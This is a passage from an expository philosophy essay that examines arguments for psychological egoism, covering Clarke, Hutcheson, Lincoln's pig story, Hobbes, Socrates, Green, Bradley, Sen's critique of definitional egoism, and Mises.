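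The philosopher Robert Stewart accused Clarke of equivocating on "uneasy". He argued that (1) is true only if the word covers even the faintest dissatisfaction. But Clarke also claims that if we cannot be easy without a thing, it is necessary to our happiness, and this is plausible only if the discomfort is serious, since people can be happy while slightly uneasy. Tilley thinks Clarke can escape this objection. Clarke generally uses "happiness" and "pleasure" interchangeably, so we can read him as talking about sources of pleasure throughout. If pleasure includes relief from even the slightest discomfort, "uneasy" can have its weak sense in both premises, and the argument is valid.

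Tilley does doubt (1). If he read about a distant stranger trying to make the world's largest popcorn ball, he would want her to succeed, but he would not feel uneasy about it. Clarke might answer that such an idle preference is too weak to make anyone act, and that an egoist only has to explain desires that lead to action.

The more serious problem is that (3) is not egoism. Pam may ultimately want Jim to be safe and also expect to feel relieved when he is. To get egoism, Clarke needs the stronger conclusion that we desire things because we regard them as pleasures or as means to pleasure. To keep the argument valid, he would have to strengthen (2) to the claim that anyone uneasy about the lack of something desires it for the sake of pleasure. But (2) was plausible only because a person who is uneasy about a lack will expect relief when it ends. It does not follow that she wants to end the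 lack for the sake of the relief.

Francis Hutcheson, whose moral theory Clarke was attacking, makes a related point in his *Essay on the Passions* (1728). Tilley suspects it was aimed at Clarke, though Hutcheson doesn't name him in the passage. Hutcheson grants that uneasiness accompanies desire and that joy follows when we get what we want. But he says the uneasiness cannot be the motive for the desire, because we do not feel it until we have the desire. He adds that the joy is greater the more strongly we wanted the thing. If we formed desires to obtain this joy, he argues, we might want to turn over a straw as violently as we want wealth or power, since a violent enough desire would make even that delightful.

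Hutcheson's argument allows that some desires are self-interested. Someone may want to rescue a rich man for the reward. But relief and the joy of success are the only benefits that an egoist could plausibly claim to find in getting anything we want. If Hutcheson is right that we do not form our desires for the sake of these, the egoist has to find some other benefit in each case, with no guarantee in advance that there is one.

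Hutcheson's argument does not cover every kind of discomfort. Seeing someone in pain can distress us before we want anything, and we might then want to help in order to stop the distress. Hutcheson accepts that people can desire to remove such discomfort, so he leaves open the possibility that Hobbes gave alms only to relieve his own distress at seeing the beggar.

### Lincoln and the pigs

The best-known example of someone claiming this motive comes from a story about Abraham Lincoln, which Feinberg quotes and calls perhaps apocryphal. Lincoln was telling a fellow coach passenger that selfishness prompts all good deeds. As they crossed a bridge over a slough, they saw a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were stuck in the mud and about to drown. Lincoln had the driver stop, ran back and lifted the piglets onto the bank. When his companion asked where the selfishness was in that,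 Lincoln called the rescue "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying.

Lincoln says that he would have been troubled if he had gone on, and that he stopped the coach in order not to be troubled. The first statement does not establish the second. If he wanted the piglets to live for their own sake, he would also have been troubled by leaving them, just as a parent who loves her child will be miserable if the child is ill. Feinberg argues further that Lincoln could not have gained peace of mind from the rescue unless he already cared about the piglets. Feinberg is trying to refute egoism, but Lincoln's argument fails even if Feinberg is wrong.

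Lincoln could still have been right about himself. Sidgwick observes that the easiest way to escape the pain of sympathy is often to think about something else. He says we sometimes feel an impulse to do this and can distinguish it from the impulse to help, which can be far stronger than any pain we feel. He adds that a true story of suffering may excite us rather pleasantly, as a tragedy does, and still make us want to relieve the sufferer, even if we must sacrifice something to do so.

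In another version of the story, Lincoln did try the easier way. A contributor to the forum thread *An "out-of-character" moment for Lincoln?* (2014) quotes it from a collection by J. B. McClure. Lincoln, riding alone in new clothes, saw a single pig stuck in the mud and rode on so as not to spoil his clothes. Two miles later he still could not get the pig out of his mind, so he went back, used old rails to build a way down to it, and dragged it out. When he examined his motive afterwards, he first thought it was pure benevolence, but concluded that he had wanted to "take a pain out of his mind".

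This version is better for the egoist because it suggests that Lincoln could get relief only by rescuing the pig. To find out whether relief was all he wanted, we would need to know what he would have done if he could have gotten it another way. Suppose that after two miles someone had offered him a harmless drug that would make him forget the pig. If he wanted only to be rid of the pain, he should have chosen the drug over a rescue that would dirty his clothes.

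If Lincoln had refused the drug, an egoist could say that the thought of leaving the pig to die was too painful. That may be true, but Moore's distinction applies to pains as well as pleasures. A painful thought about a pig may move someone to save it without his thinking about his own pain. Whether Lincoln was thinking about the pig or about his pain is a question only about Lincoln, but he meant his remark in the coach to apply to everyone.

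### Fulfilment and felt satisfaction

The word "satisfaction" makes the hunger model seem more obvious than it is. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, May quotes Bernard Williams's distinction, from the 1973 essay *Egoism and Altruism*, between "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire" and "desiring one's own satisfaction". Satisfying a desire, in the sense that applies to every desire, just means that what the person wanted comes about, whereas her own satisfaction ordinarily means a pleasant feeling.

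Feinberg makes the same distinction by contrasting the fulfilment of a desire with the gratification that sometimes follows. He notes that people who get what they wanted often feel nothing special, or even feel worse. Here are the four possible combinations:

| What happens | Does the desired thing come about? | Does the person feel satisfied about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jim gets out, and Pam sees him safe in the street | Yes | Yes |
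| The children prosper long after their parent's death | Yes | No |
| Jim dies, but someone mistakenly tells Pam that he is safe | No | Yes |
| Jim dies, and Pam knows it | No | No |

In the second row, the parent has no feeling at all when her desire is fulfilled. In the third, Pam has the feeling but not what she wanted. If she later learned the truth, she would say that she had never got what she wanted, not that she had got it and then lost it. This is hard to explain if all she wanted was the feeling, which she did have for a while.

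The egoist who overlooks the distinction reasons that everyone who acts on a desire is trying to satisfy it, that satisfaction is a pleasant feeling, and that everyone is therefore trying to get a pleasant feeling. But the egoist is using "satisfaction" in two senses. Pam was trying to satisfy her desire only in the sense that she was trying to make Jim safe. Feinberg adds that if "satisfaction" means fulfilment, then saying that we always get satisfaction from getting what we want is saying only that we get what we want when we get it.

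Pointing out the equivocation does not refute an egoist who explicitly claims that every desire is for the feeling of satisfaction. How closely wanting something goes with liking it is an experimental question, but if she also shows that fulfilment and the feeling nearly always occur together, apart from unusual cases like the parent's, she may argue that a feeling which so regularly follows our actions must be their purpose.

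Feinberg answers this argument with an example from William James. An ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. The captain knows before he sails that the ship will burn coal, so even a consequence that an agent fully expects need not be her purpose. We can tell what the voyage is for by imagining the crossing without the coal-burning, and the coal-burning without the crossing. The company would still send the ship if it could cross without coal, but burning the same amount of coal in port would not serve the purpose of the voyage.

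An egoist may object that the company regards coal as a cost, whereas people like feeling satisfied. But people can welcome a consequence without acting for the sake of it. A doctor may be glad that her patients are grateful and still treat them just as carefully when they are not. Kraut similarly argues that if someone helps a stranger and later looks back on it with pleasure, it does not follow that he was using the stranger as a means to feeling good.

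James allowed that a steamer might occasionally go to sea just to try out its coal. Similarly, some people probably do help others for the warm feeling it gives them, and Pam could be one of them. We cannot tell from her satisfaction afterwards whether she helped for that reason.

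## Arguments that define the good as what the agent seeks

An egoist can drop the claim that Pam was after a feeling and argue from the word "good" instead. People act to bring about things they regard as good. If whatever Pam pursues counts as a good to her, then she was pursuing a good to herself when she went in after Jim, no matter what she expected to feel afterwards. Hobbes appears to reason this way in *Leviathan* (1651). Plato has Socrates make a similar claim about desire. The Victorian philosophers T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley held that an agent always seeks her own satisfaction, but denied that this makes everyone selfish.

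### Hobbes's definition of good

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people who give up their rights must hope for something in exchange, because they act voluntarily and "of the voluntary acts of every man, the object is some good to ...". He argues in chapter 15 that nobody gives a gift without intending some good to himself, since giving is also voluntary. Hobbes infers people's purpose solely from the fact that they act voluntarily, and doesn't support the inference by describing people who make contracts or gifts. This suggests that he thought the conclusion followed from the concept of voluntary action.

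This would suit his general method. Hobbes admired geometry for starting from definitions, and he blamed the absurdities of philosophers on their failure to do the same. The definitions he needs here are in chapter 6. He defines the will as the last desire a person has before acting, so there is a desire behind every voluntary act. He also holds that "whatsoever is the object of any man's appetite or desire" is what that man calls good. Together these give a short argument:

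(1) Every voluntary act aims at something the agent desires.

(2) Whatever a person desires, he calls good.

(3) So every voluntary act aims at something the agent calls good.

The words "to himself" may also follow from Hobbes's view that people always use "good" and "evil" "with relation to the person that useth them". If Pam calls the rescue good and an enemy of Jim's calls it evil, neither is mistaken about the rescue, since each is expressing a desire or an aversion. We could therefore say that the rescue is good to Pam and evil to the enemy. But "good to Pam" then means only that Pam wants the rescue, not that it will make her better off.

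Nothing in the argument limits what people can desire. In the same chapter Hobbes lists "desire of good to another" among the passions, and calls it benevolence, good will or charity. If Pam has this desire, she calls Jim's safety good and satisfies (3) by pursuing it. She would also satisfy (3) if she hated Jim and went in to lock the door on him. To get egoism, Hobbes would need the further premise that people desire, and so call good, only what they expect to benefit them, which his definition does not imply.

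Hobbes also says that all desire is "accompanied with some delight more or less". He explains this physically. Desire is a small motion in the body, and the accompanying delight seems to him to strengthen the "vital motion" of blood and breath that keeps a person alive. Jean Hampton found a kind of egoism in this theory, on which people desire things because satisfying their desires increases their vital motion. Coady (1990), in *Hobbes and 'The Beautiful Axiom'*, thinks it confusing to call the mechanism self-interested. As he and Hampton both recognise, it leaves open what people desire, so it is compatible with widespread altruism. Similarly, a child may want cake because sugar helped her ancestors to survive, without thinking about survival herself.

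### What Hobbes needed "good to himself" to mean

Hobbes seems to have wanted a stronger claim than his definition supports. Later in chapter 14 he argues that a man cannot give up the right to resist people who are trying to kill him, whatever he says or signs, because "he cannot be understood to aim thereby at any good to himself". This argument would fail if a good to himself were anything he wanted, because a martyr may want to die without resisting. Hobbes adds that no benefit follows from submitting to wounds or imprisonment, so he is evidently using "good" to mean benefit.

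Hobbes's remarks on gratitude in chapter 15 have the same implication. He says that people who receive gifts should not make the giver regret his kindness, because nobody will begin to be benevolent if they expect to miss out on the good they intend for themselves. But ingratitude disappoints a giver who wanted thanks or a favour in return, not one who wanted only to feed a hungry family, since the family has eaten.

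Hobbes says that a person who gives freely may hope to gain friendship or services, earn a reputation for charity or magnanimity, receive a reward in heaven, or "deliver his mind from the pain of compassion". He seems to give this last motive for his own charity in Aubrey's story of the beggar. Slomp, in *On Benevolence and Love of Others*, quotes his full answer, in which he says that the alms, by giving the man some relief, "doth also ease me".

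If Hobbes had relied on his definition of good, he could have answered that he wanted the beggar to have some relief, and that this relief was therefore a good to himself. Instead he mentioned a separate benefit, his own ease. That makes the story better evidence of egoism than the definition, although the word "also" suggests that his own ease was not all he wanted.

Elsewhere Hobbes mentions motives that look less self-interested. In chapter 15 he describes a rare "nobleness or gallantness of courage" that makes a man scorn to owe his contentment to fraud or a broken promise. He also says that most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. An egoist could suggest that the first man enjoys his pride and the others enjoy their triumph, but she would be adding an explanation that the definition of good does not require.

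### The dispute over Hobbes's egoism

Butler took Hobbes to be making a substantive claim about human nature. In *The Elements of Law*, written about a decade before *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that charity consists in a man's thought that he can help other people get what they want as well as getting what he wants himself, and that nothing gives him better proof of his own power. In a note to his first sermon, Butler imagines a learned man who looks into his own mind to find out what benevolence is, and concludes that it is "only the love of power, and delight in the exercise of it". Butler replies that we often wish people well when we have no power to help them, and that someone who delighted only in exercising power might as well be cruel as kind. Both are objections to a theory about what benevolent people want, and would be irrelevant if Hobbes had meant only that benevolent people act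 on desires of their own.

David Hume read Hobbes more charitably, according to Slomp. He thought a follower of Hobbes could accept that sincere friendship exists, and then use a "philosophical chemistry" to resolve it into self-love. Slomp considers this close to a tautological reading, on which calling a motive self-love rules nothing out. But Hume also describes the theory as holding that people unknowingly seek only their own gratification, which is a claim about hidden motives that could be false.

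Bernard Gert disputed the egoistic reading of Hobbes in a 1967 essay, *Hobbes and Psychological Egoism*. He distinguished psychological egoism from what he called tautological egoism, the view that people always act to satisfy their own desires, whatever those desires are. Tautological egoism allows for benevolent and conscientious actions, and Gert thought it was the only egoism in Hobbes's mature theory. He conceded that the charge of psychological egoism was partly justified against *The Elements of Law*. Sreedhar, reviewing Gert's later book *Hobbes: Prince of Peace* (2010), explains that tautological egoism is true by definition for Hobbes because of how he defines voluntary action, the will and good.

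Besides Hobbes's definition of benevolence, Gert pointed to passages in which people make sacrifices for those they love or for their honour, and to Hobbes's view that false moral opinions, not self-interest, cause civil wars. He also argued that Hobbes's political theory needs only the assumption that altruism is limited. Sreedhar finds Gert's case convincing, though she admits that on a natural reading Hobbes's remarks are ambivalent and perhaps inconsistent. Steinberg (2025), in *Spinoza's Motivational Pluralism*, observes that scholars have more or less stopped portraying Hobbes as a psychological egoist since Gert's 1967 essay. Slomp reports that the usual view now is that Hobbes thought disinterested benevolence possible but uncommon.

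Slomp thinks Hobbes had no political reason to settle the matter. A judge who bends the law for his brother does the same damage whether he acts out of love or in hope of a favour. This may explain why Hobbes was content to write, in a passage about choosing arbitrators, that "every man is presumed to do all things in order to his own benefit". We can sensibly presume this of anyone who wants to judge his own case, even if we don't believe it of everyone.

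A. P. Martinich replied to Gert in 2012 that even if Hobbes was not a psychological egoist, he seems to have been a "desire egoist". Martinich says that this position, as Hobbes understood it, implies that a person acts at least for his own good in every action. The words "at least" allow Pam to act for Jim's sake as well. If "his own good" means his benefit, then on this reading Hobbes denies only that anyone acts purely for another person's sake. That is one of the two weaker claims that Kraut distinguishes from full egoism, and it too would need an argument beyond the definition of good.

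The two senses of "good" also affect what Hobbes can say about morality. In a 1959 article quoted in Worsnip's *Hobbes and normative egoism*, Thomas Nagel took Hobbes to hold that nobody can act voluntarily without "having as an object his own personal good". Nagel concluded that *Leviathan* has no place for genuine moral obligation, because an obligation must at least be able to conflict with self-interest. This is a serious problem for Hobbes if "good" means benefit. But if it means whatever the agent desires, a man can want to keep a promise that will ruin him, and keeping it will still be a good to him in the sense Hobbes's claim requires.

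The a priori question doesn't depend much on which reading of Hobbes is right, because no single reading gives the egoist a claim that both follows from definitions and rules out altruism. The claim Gert finds in Hobbes follows from definitions, but an altruist can accept it. An altruist must reject the claim Butler attributes to Hobbes, but that claim is a theory of human nature, so we would have to test it, as Butler did, against what people are like.

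### Socrates on desiring good things

Long before Hobbes, Plato had Socrates argue that everyone desires good things. Hobbes thinks people call things good because they desire them, but for Socrates the belief that something is good comes first and explains the desire. In the *Meno*, Meno suggests that virtue is the desire for fine things together with the power to get them. Socrates replies that the desire cannot be what makes someone virtuous, since everybody has it. Many people who pursue bad things mistake them for good ones, so they still want what they believe is good.

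Meno thinks some people want bad things while knowing that they are bad. Socrates gets him to agree that to desire something is to want it to become one's own. Socrates then argues that anyone who knows that something is bad knows that it harms whoever has it. People are miserable insofar as they are harmed, and nobody wants to be miserable. He concludes that nobody wants things they know are bad.

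This argument looks egoistic because it explains desire by the benefit or harm to the person who has it, but the agent's own interest enters only when Meno agrees that desiring a thing is wanting it to become one's own. He might naturally say this about gold or public office, the kinds of goods he has in mind. It is much less natural to say about Jim's safety, which Pam can want without wanting to acquire it. The argument also uses "bad" to mean harmful to the possessor. At most it shows that nobody wants to have what she knows will harm her, and an altruist who wants something for Jim can accept that.

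The egoist needs the stronger claim that people want things only if they expect to benefit from them. Socrates comes closer to this in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*, where he argues with Polus, an admirer of tyrants. Many things we do, such as walking or sailing, are neither good nor bad in themselves. Socrates says we do them for the sake of something good, as a patient drinks unpleasant medicine to be healthy. We walk, he says, because we think it better. He then asks whether a ruler who kills or banishes someone does so because he thinks it better *for himself*, and Polus agrees.

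Polus has no reason to object, since he admires tyrants for what they get out of their power. But the general claim about walking did not include the words "for himself". Suppose Socrates is right that Pam climbs the stairs only because she thinks it better than not climbing them. She may think it better because Jim will live. She is then acting for the sake of something that seems good to her, but it does not follow that it seems good *for* her.

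Socrates argues in the *Gorgias* that it is worse to do injustice than to suffer it, because injustice harms the soul of the person who does it. He might reply on this basis that a brave rescue benefits Pam more than safety would, so that what is good and what is good for her coincide. But Pam could believe this too and still go in for Jim's sake, just as an honest shopkeeper may believe that honesty is good for trade without being honest for that reason.

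### Green and Bradley on self-satisfaction

Green and Bradley make a stronger claim than Socrates needs, because they hold that what an agent wills always includes some idea of herself. In *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883), Green uses the example of Esau, who in the Book of Genesis sells his birthright to his brother for a bowl of stew. Green thinks that hunger alone could not be the motive of an act for which Esau is responsible. A hungry animal simply eats, but Esau is aware of himself as distinct from his hunger, and he must regard the meal as something that will satisfy him. His motive is the idea of himself as finding his good, for the moment, in eating. Green says something similar about every action for which a person is responsible.

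Green holds that good and bad people all seek self-satisfaction, and that where they seek it makes them good or bad. He draws no egoistic conclusion from this. A person may regard something as his own good, Green says, only because he takes an interest in other people, and he may pursue it although it will cause him great suffering. A man who seeks satisfaction in the welfare of others can want it for them as ends in themselves, not as a means to his own pleasure.

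Bradley had taken a similar view in *Ethical Studies* (1876). He thinks an end can move me only if I identify myself with it, so that I realise myself in achieving it. In a chapter on selfishness and self-sacrifice, he denies that this makes every action selfish. Everybody realises himself in what he does, he argues, but the selfish man cares about other things and people only as far as they serve his private comfort or advantage. Like Butler, Bradley wants to keep a word that distinguishes some people's motives from others'.

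Whether an altruist has to reject any of this depends on what "seeking self-satisfaction" adds to "wanting something and acting to get it". On one interpretation it adds only that Pam has made the rescue her own aim. She has considered her impulse to run upstairs, rather than merely feeling it, and decided to act on it, and she will not be satisfied until Jim is out. An altruist can accept all of this, because an aim Pam has adopted may still concern only Jim, just as a policy a town council has adopted may concern only the drains.

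On a more ambitious interpretation, Pam's aim includes a state of herself. She wants to be a person who has found satisfaction in Jim's safety, and she wants his safety as part of that. This resembles a form of egoism Steinberg describes, on which people desire many things for their own sakes but always intend to benefit themselves. Green's theory is not egoistic even in this sense if he is right that other people can be ends for the agent. Pam may intend to benefit Jim for his own sake and also see his safety as her own good. On this interpretation, Green would have to deny that anyone acts for another's sake *alone*, but he could still allow that people act for one another's sake.

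Green's argument does not establish even that much. It starts from the plausible idea that a responsible agent has to make an impulse her own before she acts on it. That describes how Pam comes to have her aim, but it doesn't show that she is part of what she aims at. Green's own account of concern for others also makes it hard to treat her satisfaction as the purpose of the rescue. Pam can find satisfaction in Jim's safety only because she already cares about him. If she stopped caring, his safety would no longer satisfy her, and she could not get the same satisfaction by rescuing something she didn't care about.

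The parent who provides for her children after her death is a harder case for the ambitious interpretation. She may see their future as her own good and as a continuation of her life's work, but she may equally think only about what they will need when she is gone. Green would need further evidence about her thoughts to claim that she must also be imagining herself as satisfied, since she can care about their future without doing so.

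## Arguments that define self-interest as whatever a person prefers

An egoist who has no use for Green's theory of the self can start from something more familiar. People do what they most want to do, and it seems to be in a person's interest to get what she most wants. This gives another short argument:

(1) Whenever people act intentionally, they do what they most want to do.

(2) Getting what one most wants is in one's own interest.

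(3) So whenever people act intentionally, they pursue their own interest.

Pam could have stayed in the street. She may have been terrified, but she must have preferred going in to leaving Jim there, or she would not have gone. The egoist concludes that she was pursuing her own interest.

Premise (2) can be a theory or a definition. Some philosophers hold, as a theory of well-being, that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, and they could be wrong. The egoist's argument is tighter if (2) is a definition. If "her own interest" means whatever Pam prefers, then pursuing what she prefers is pursuing her own interest, and (3) follows from (1). A critic can then accept the whole argument and still deny that its conclusion is psychological egoism.

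### Two soldiers and a grenade

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism, Shaver describes how an egoist might come to use this definition. A soldier throws himself onto a grenade to save the people around him. The egoist suggests that he chose death over years of guilt. Shaver replies that this may be true of some soldiers, but we have no reason to think it is true of all of them. Besides, a soldier may feel guilty only because he already wanted, for its own sake, to do what he thought right. The egoist then says that some such explanation *must* be correct, because the soldier did what he most wanted to do.

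Shaver agrees that if self-interest is the satisfaction of all one's preferences, the soldier acted in his self-interest. But he calls this version of egoism trivially true. He compares the soldier with another who pushes someone else onto the grenade to save himself. Both men do what they most want, so under this version they are equally self-interested, although we ordinarily think they differ greatly.

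An egoist who believed the story about guilt would say that both men acted ultimately for their own good, which would be a surprising claim about the first man. The trivial version yields the same verdict, but its fault is that we learn nothing new about him from it. He wanted the others to live, expected nothing for himself, and died for it. He counts as self-interested only because he acted on a preference, and we still need words for the difference between him and the man who pushed. Butler made the same complaint about people who called every affection self-love.

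As with the ownership argument, counting only a person's preferences about himself does not help the egoist. The second soldier's preference for his own survival clearly counts, but the first soldier's strongest preference may have been only about the others.

The definition also has the odd result that people serve their own interest even when they act imprudently. In *The Myth of Egoism*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) discusses the principle that a rational person should satisfy as many of her desires as possible. The principle concerns how people should choose, but some of its defenders also assume that people "really" want only what is consistent with their happiness. Korsgaard finds this psychological hypothesis "not only false but hilarious". A heroin addict plainly wants heroin, and if his interest is whatever he prefers when he acts, then every dose he chooses to take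 serves his interest.

An egoist might answer that the addict's interest is what he *would* prefer if he were thinking clearly. That makes (2) more plausible, but it makes (1) false, because people often fail to do what they would prefer if thinking clearly. The argument needs "what one most wants" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means whatever the person ends up choosing, (1) holds, but (2) is doubtful unless it is just a definition.

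Korsgaard thinks the word "interest" is dangerous for a related reason. A person's interests are sometimes simply her desires, but saying that she has an interest in something can also imply that she has good reason to pursue it. When the egoist says that the soldier was pursuing his interest, we naturally assume that he stood to gain something, even though by the egoist's definition he only had a desire.

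### Preference and utility in economics

Economists often say that people maximise their own utility, which sounds like egoism, and some have stated an egoistic principle outright. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen quotes Francis Edgeworth's 1881 claim that every agent is "actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth called this the first principle of economics, yet he thought that most actual people were "impure" egoists. He used the principle because he considered it close enough to the truth in war and trade.

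Sen thinks economists kept the assumption partly because of the question they were asking. In a standard text on markets, Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn asked whether an economy of self-interested people *could* distribute resources coherently. Asking that question requires imagining self-interested people, but it doesn't require believing that everyone is self-interested.

The more philosophical reason is how economists define their terms. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options a person prefers. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water. We can represent her choices by assigning 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water. The numbers 100, 7 and 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters here. Each time, she chose the drink with the higher number, so she maximised her utility.

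If a person's choices among a finite number of options fit a single ranking, we can give each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. We could not do this for someone who chose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. The first two choices require tea's number to be higher than water's, but the third requires it to be lower. The method therefore requires consistent choices, but the person may choose for any reason, and the options need not be things for that person.

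Suppose I can keep something valuable or give it to you, and the payoffs measure how much each of us benefits. If I keep it, I get 10 and you get 0. If I give it away, I get 4 and you get 9. I care about your benefit almost as much as my own, and this formula represents my preferences:

utility = my payoff + 0.8 × your payoff

Keeping has a utility of 10 + (0.8 × 0) = 10. Giving has a utility of 4 + (0.8 × 9) = 11.2. I therefore give, which maximises my utility even though it lowers my own payoff from 10 to 4. The additional 1.2 in utility means only that I prefer giving, not that giving benefits me.

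We can change how much I care about you by changing the weight of 0.8. Suppose I can also harm you, which would leave me with 4 and you with −9.

| Weight on your payoff | Utility of keeping | Utility of giving | Utility of harming | What I do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Keep |
| 0.8 | 10 | 11.2 | −3.2 | Give |
| −0.8 | 10 | −3.2 | 11.2 | Harm |

I maximise my utility in every row, whether I am indifferent to you, fond of you or spiteful. When I am spiteful, I give up as much as when I am fond of you, and my utility is the same, 11.2.

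In these terms, psychological egoism is roughly the claim that the weight is always zero once the payoffs include every benefit the agent expects. An egoist could defend it by saying that we have left something out of my payoff from giving. Perhaps I expect gratitude or a warm feeling worth more than 6 to me, so giving benefits me more than keeping does. This is a hypothesis about what I expect, and it may be false. The fact that I maximise my utility is no evidence for it, because I would have done so whatever the weight was.

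The formula does not prove that I am an altruist either. If the payoffs leave out my feelings, the weight of 0.8 may reflect the pleasure I hope to get from your success. To find out whether I want you to do well for your own sake, we need to know why I rank the options as I do.

Part of the confusion comes from the history of the word "utility". *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the classical models of utility maximisation started from preferences and gave them a definite content, such as a preference for whatever yielded more pleasure or satisfaction. Revealed preference theory instead starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal way of representing them. "Everyone maximises utility" is a bold psychological claim if utility is pleasure, but it means only that everyone chooses consistently if utility is a number that represents choices.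 An egoist who defends the sentence in its modern sense and then infers that people seek only their own pleasure is equivocating.

### Sen on egoism by definition

Sen calls the resulting doctrine "definitional egoism". If a person chooses one thing over another, the theorist says the choice reveals a preference, then defines the person's utility as a numerical representation of that preference. Sen observes that people will then appear to maximise their own utility whether each is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". The only exceptions are people who choose inconsistently, for instance by making one choice and promptly making the opposite one.

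Sen agrees with the economist Paul Samuelson that the theory is not technically meaningless, because someone could observe inconsistent choices that fit no ranking. In practice, such observations are hard to interpret. A man who orders fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may like variety. If he reverses a choice after a year, his tastes may have changed. Sen suspected that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false.

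The theory that people's preferences are consistent does not support egoism, because it rules out inconsistent choices, not unselfish ones. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to famine relief every year, in good times and bad, fits the theory very well, while a selfish man who cannot make up his mind may not. Evidence that people were perfectly consistent would therefore not show whether any of them cared about others.

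The theory also explains little. Sen complains that economists explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour. If we ask why the first soldier fell on the grenade, the theorist answers that he preferred to. If we ask how she knows, she can only point out that he did it. An egoist who adds that he was therefore serving his own interest tells us nothing more about him.

Sen thinks the approach presumes too little, because we can learn what people prefer and what is good for them in ways other than watching them choose. He thinks it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's welfare may be only one. He then develops an account of motives that are not concerned with the agent's welfare at all.

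Sen asks, in a passage from the same essay reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), whether a single preference ordering can reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe his actual choices. He says that a person with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool". My choice between keeping and giving shows why one ordering might not be enough. Keeping ranks first by my own benefit, with 10 against 4, but giving ranks first by what I choose. I may also think that I ought to do something more generous than either. An economist can call any of these rankings my preferences. The egoist's argument requires the rankings by choice and by benefit to be the same, and a definition cannot make them so.

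### Mises on action and uneasiness

The Austrian school economist Ludwig von Mises also thought that we could know something about every action without studying the psychology of the people who act. In "Acting Man", the first chapter of *Human Action* (1949), he claims that people always act because of some uneasiness, so a perfectly contented person would have no reason to do anything. He adds that a person who acts must imagine a more satisfactory state of affairs and expect that her action can bring it about, or at least improve matters.

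Mises argues that action always aims to remove the actor's uneasiness, so Pam, who acted, must have been uneasy and went in to relieve it. This sounds like John Clarke's argument from uneasiness, but Mises derives the uneasiness from a definition rather than from observing how people feel. He defines contentment as a state that cannot lead to action and uses "uneasiness" to mean the lack of contentment, so anyone who acts is uneasy. Pam was uneasy in this sense even if she felt perfectly calm, because she went upstairs instead of leaving things as they were.

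Mises denies that his claim bears on the dispute between egoism and altruism. He writes that some people aim only to improve their own condition, that others are at least as troubled by their neighbours' misfortunes as by their own wants, and that people can die for a cause. When he says that everyone aims at happiness, he uses the word in a "purely formal sense", and he calls the statement tautological. He means his science of action to hold for any ends, so he cannot also intend it to imply that people have only one end.

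The best reading of Mises is therefore that people act to replace a state of affairs with one they prefer. Pam prefers a state in which Jim is safe, and her uneasiness is simply her not being content with the state in which he is trapped. On this reading, she aims at Jim's safety. Mises does not reduce preference to choice, as revealed preference theory does, since he notes that a man may prefer sunshine to rain without being able to change the weather. But an altruist can accept Mises's claim about action as easily as she can accept that consistent people maximise utility.

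Mises's language does not always fit this reading. He writes of "felt uneasiness", says that action aims to make people feel happier, and praises the Epicureans, who thought that all human activity aims at a state of perfect contentment. If uneasiness is an unpleasant feeling, someone who helps a neighbour in trouble might want only to be rid of that feeling, as Lincoln said he did when he rescued the pigs. But this does not follow from Mises's definition of contentment. An egoist who cites Mises has to choose between the formal claim, which is a priori but allows altruism, and a claim about feelings, which would need evidence.

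### Whether such an egoism is empty

Feinberg suspects that many egoists end up with a theory of this kind whether they intend to or not. In a passage that May quotes in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Feinberg asks what they would count as unselfish behaviour. Until they tell us, he says, we cannot very well know what they mean by calling all voluntary behaviour selfish. If they would accept no conceivable behaviour as evidence against their claim, it must be true because of how they define "selfish".

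Feinberg supports the demand with a claim about pairs of contrasting words, such as "large" and "small" or "selfish" and "unselfish". According to Hauptli's summary, he thinks we cannot know what one word in such a pair means unless we know what the other means. If an egoist calls every motivated act "selfish", "unselfish" no longer has a use, and "All motivated acts are selfish" becomes "All motivated acts are motivated". Feinberg allows that people might find some point in adopting the new usage, but they would then need new words for the old distinction, as Butler had said of "self-love".

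Hauptli doubts that the argument from contrasting words is as strong as it looks, and cites a remark by the philosopher J. L. Mackie about good and evil. Mackie suggested that everything could have been red, and that we would then not have noticed redness and so would have had no word for it. In the same way, everyone might be self-interested even if that left us no occasion to talk about self-interest.

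The contrast also need not have actual examples. We understand the word "immortal" although it describes no human being. We can even understand a description that nothing could satisfy, such as "the largest prime number", which we use in proving that there isn't one. So an egoist who thinks she can prove altruism impossible can still answer Feinberg's demand by explaining what an altruistic motive would be, namely an ultimate desire for someone else's good.

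An egoist who defines self-interest as whatever a person prefers has to say that even a soldier who wants only for the others to live has a self-interested motive. Her definition excludes only behaviour in which the person does not act on a preference at all, such as a sneeze or a fall downstairs, and nobody has proposed such behaviour as an example of altruism.

Feinberg's complaint that egoists hold their theory immune to evidence amounts to calling it unfalsifiable, a familiar charge against scientific theories. Lander University's *Ethics*, a teaching text, calls the claim that everyone acts from self-interest "either false or meaningless". The claim is a hasty generalisation if the egoist offers it as an empirical law, and uninformative if she allows nothing to count against it.

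May replies that philosophers of science have heavily criticised the idea that a respectable theory must be falsifiable, and that an unfalsifiable theory may still be true. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses "unfalsifiable" to mean "false", but it does little for the trivial version. Its critics already grant that it is true, and object that it is true even of the generous soldier as we ordinarily describe him.

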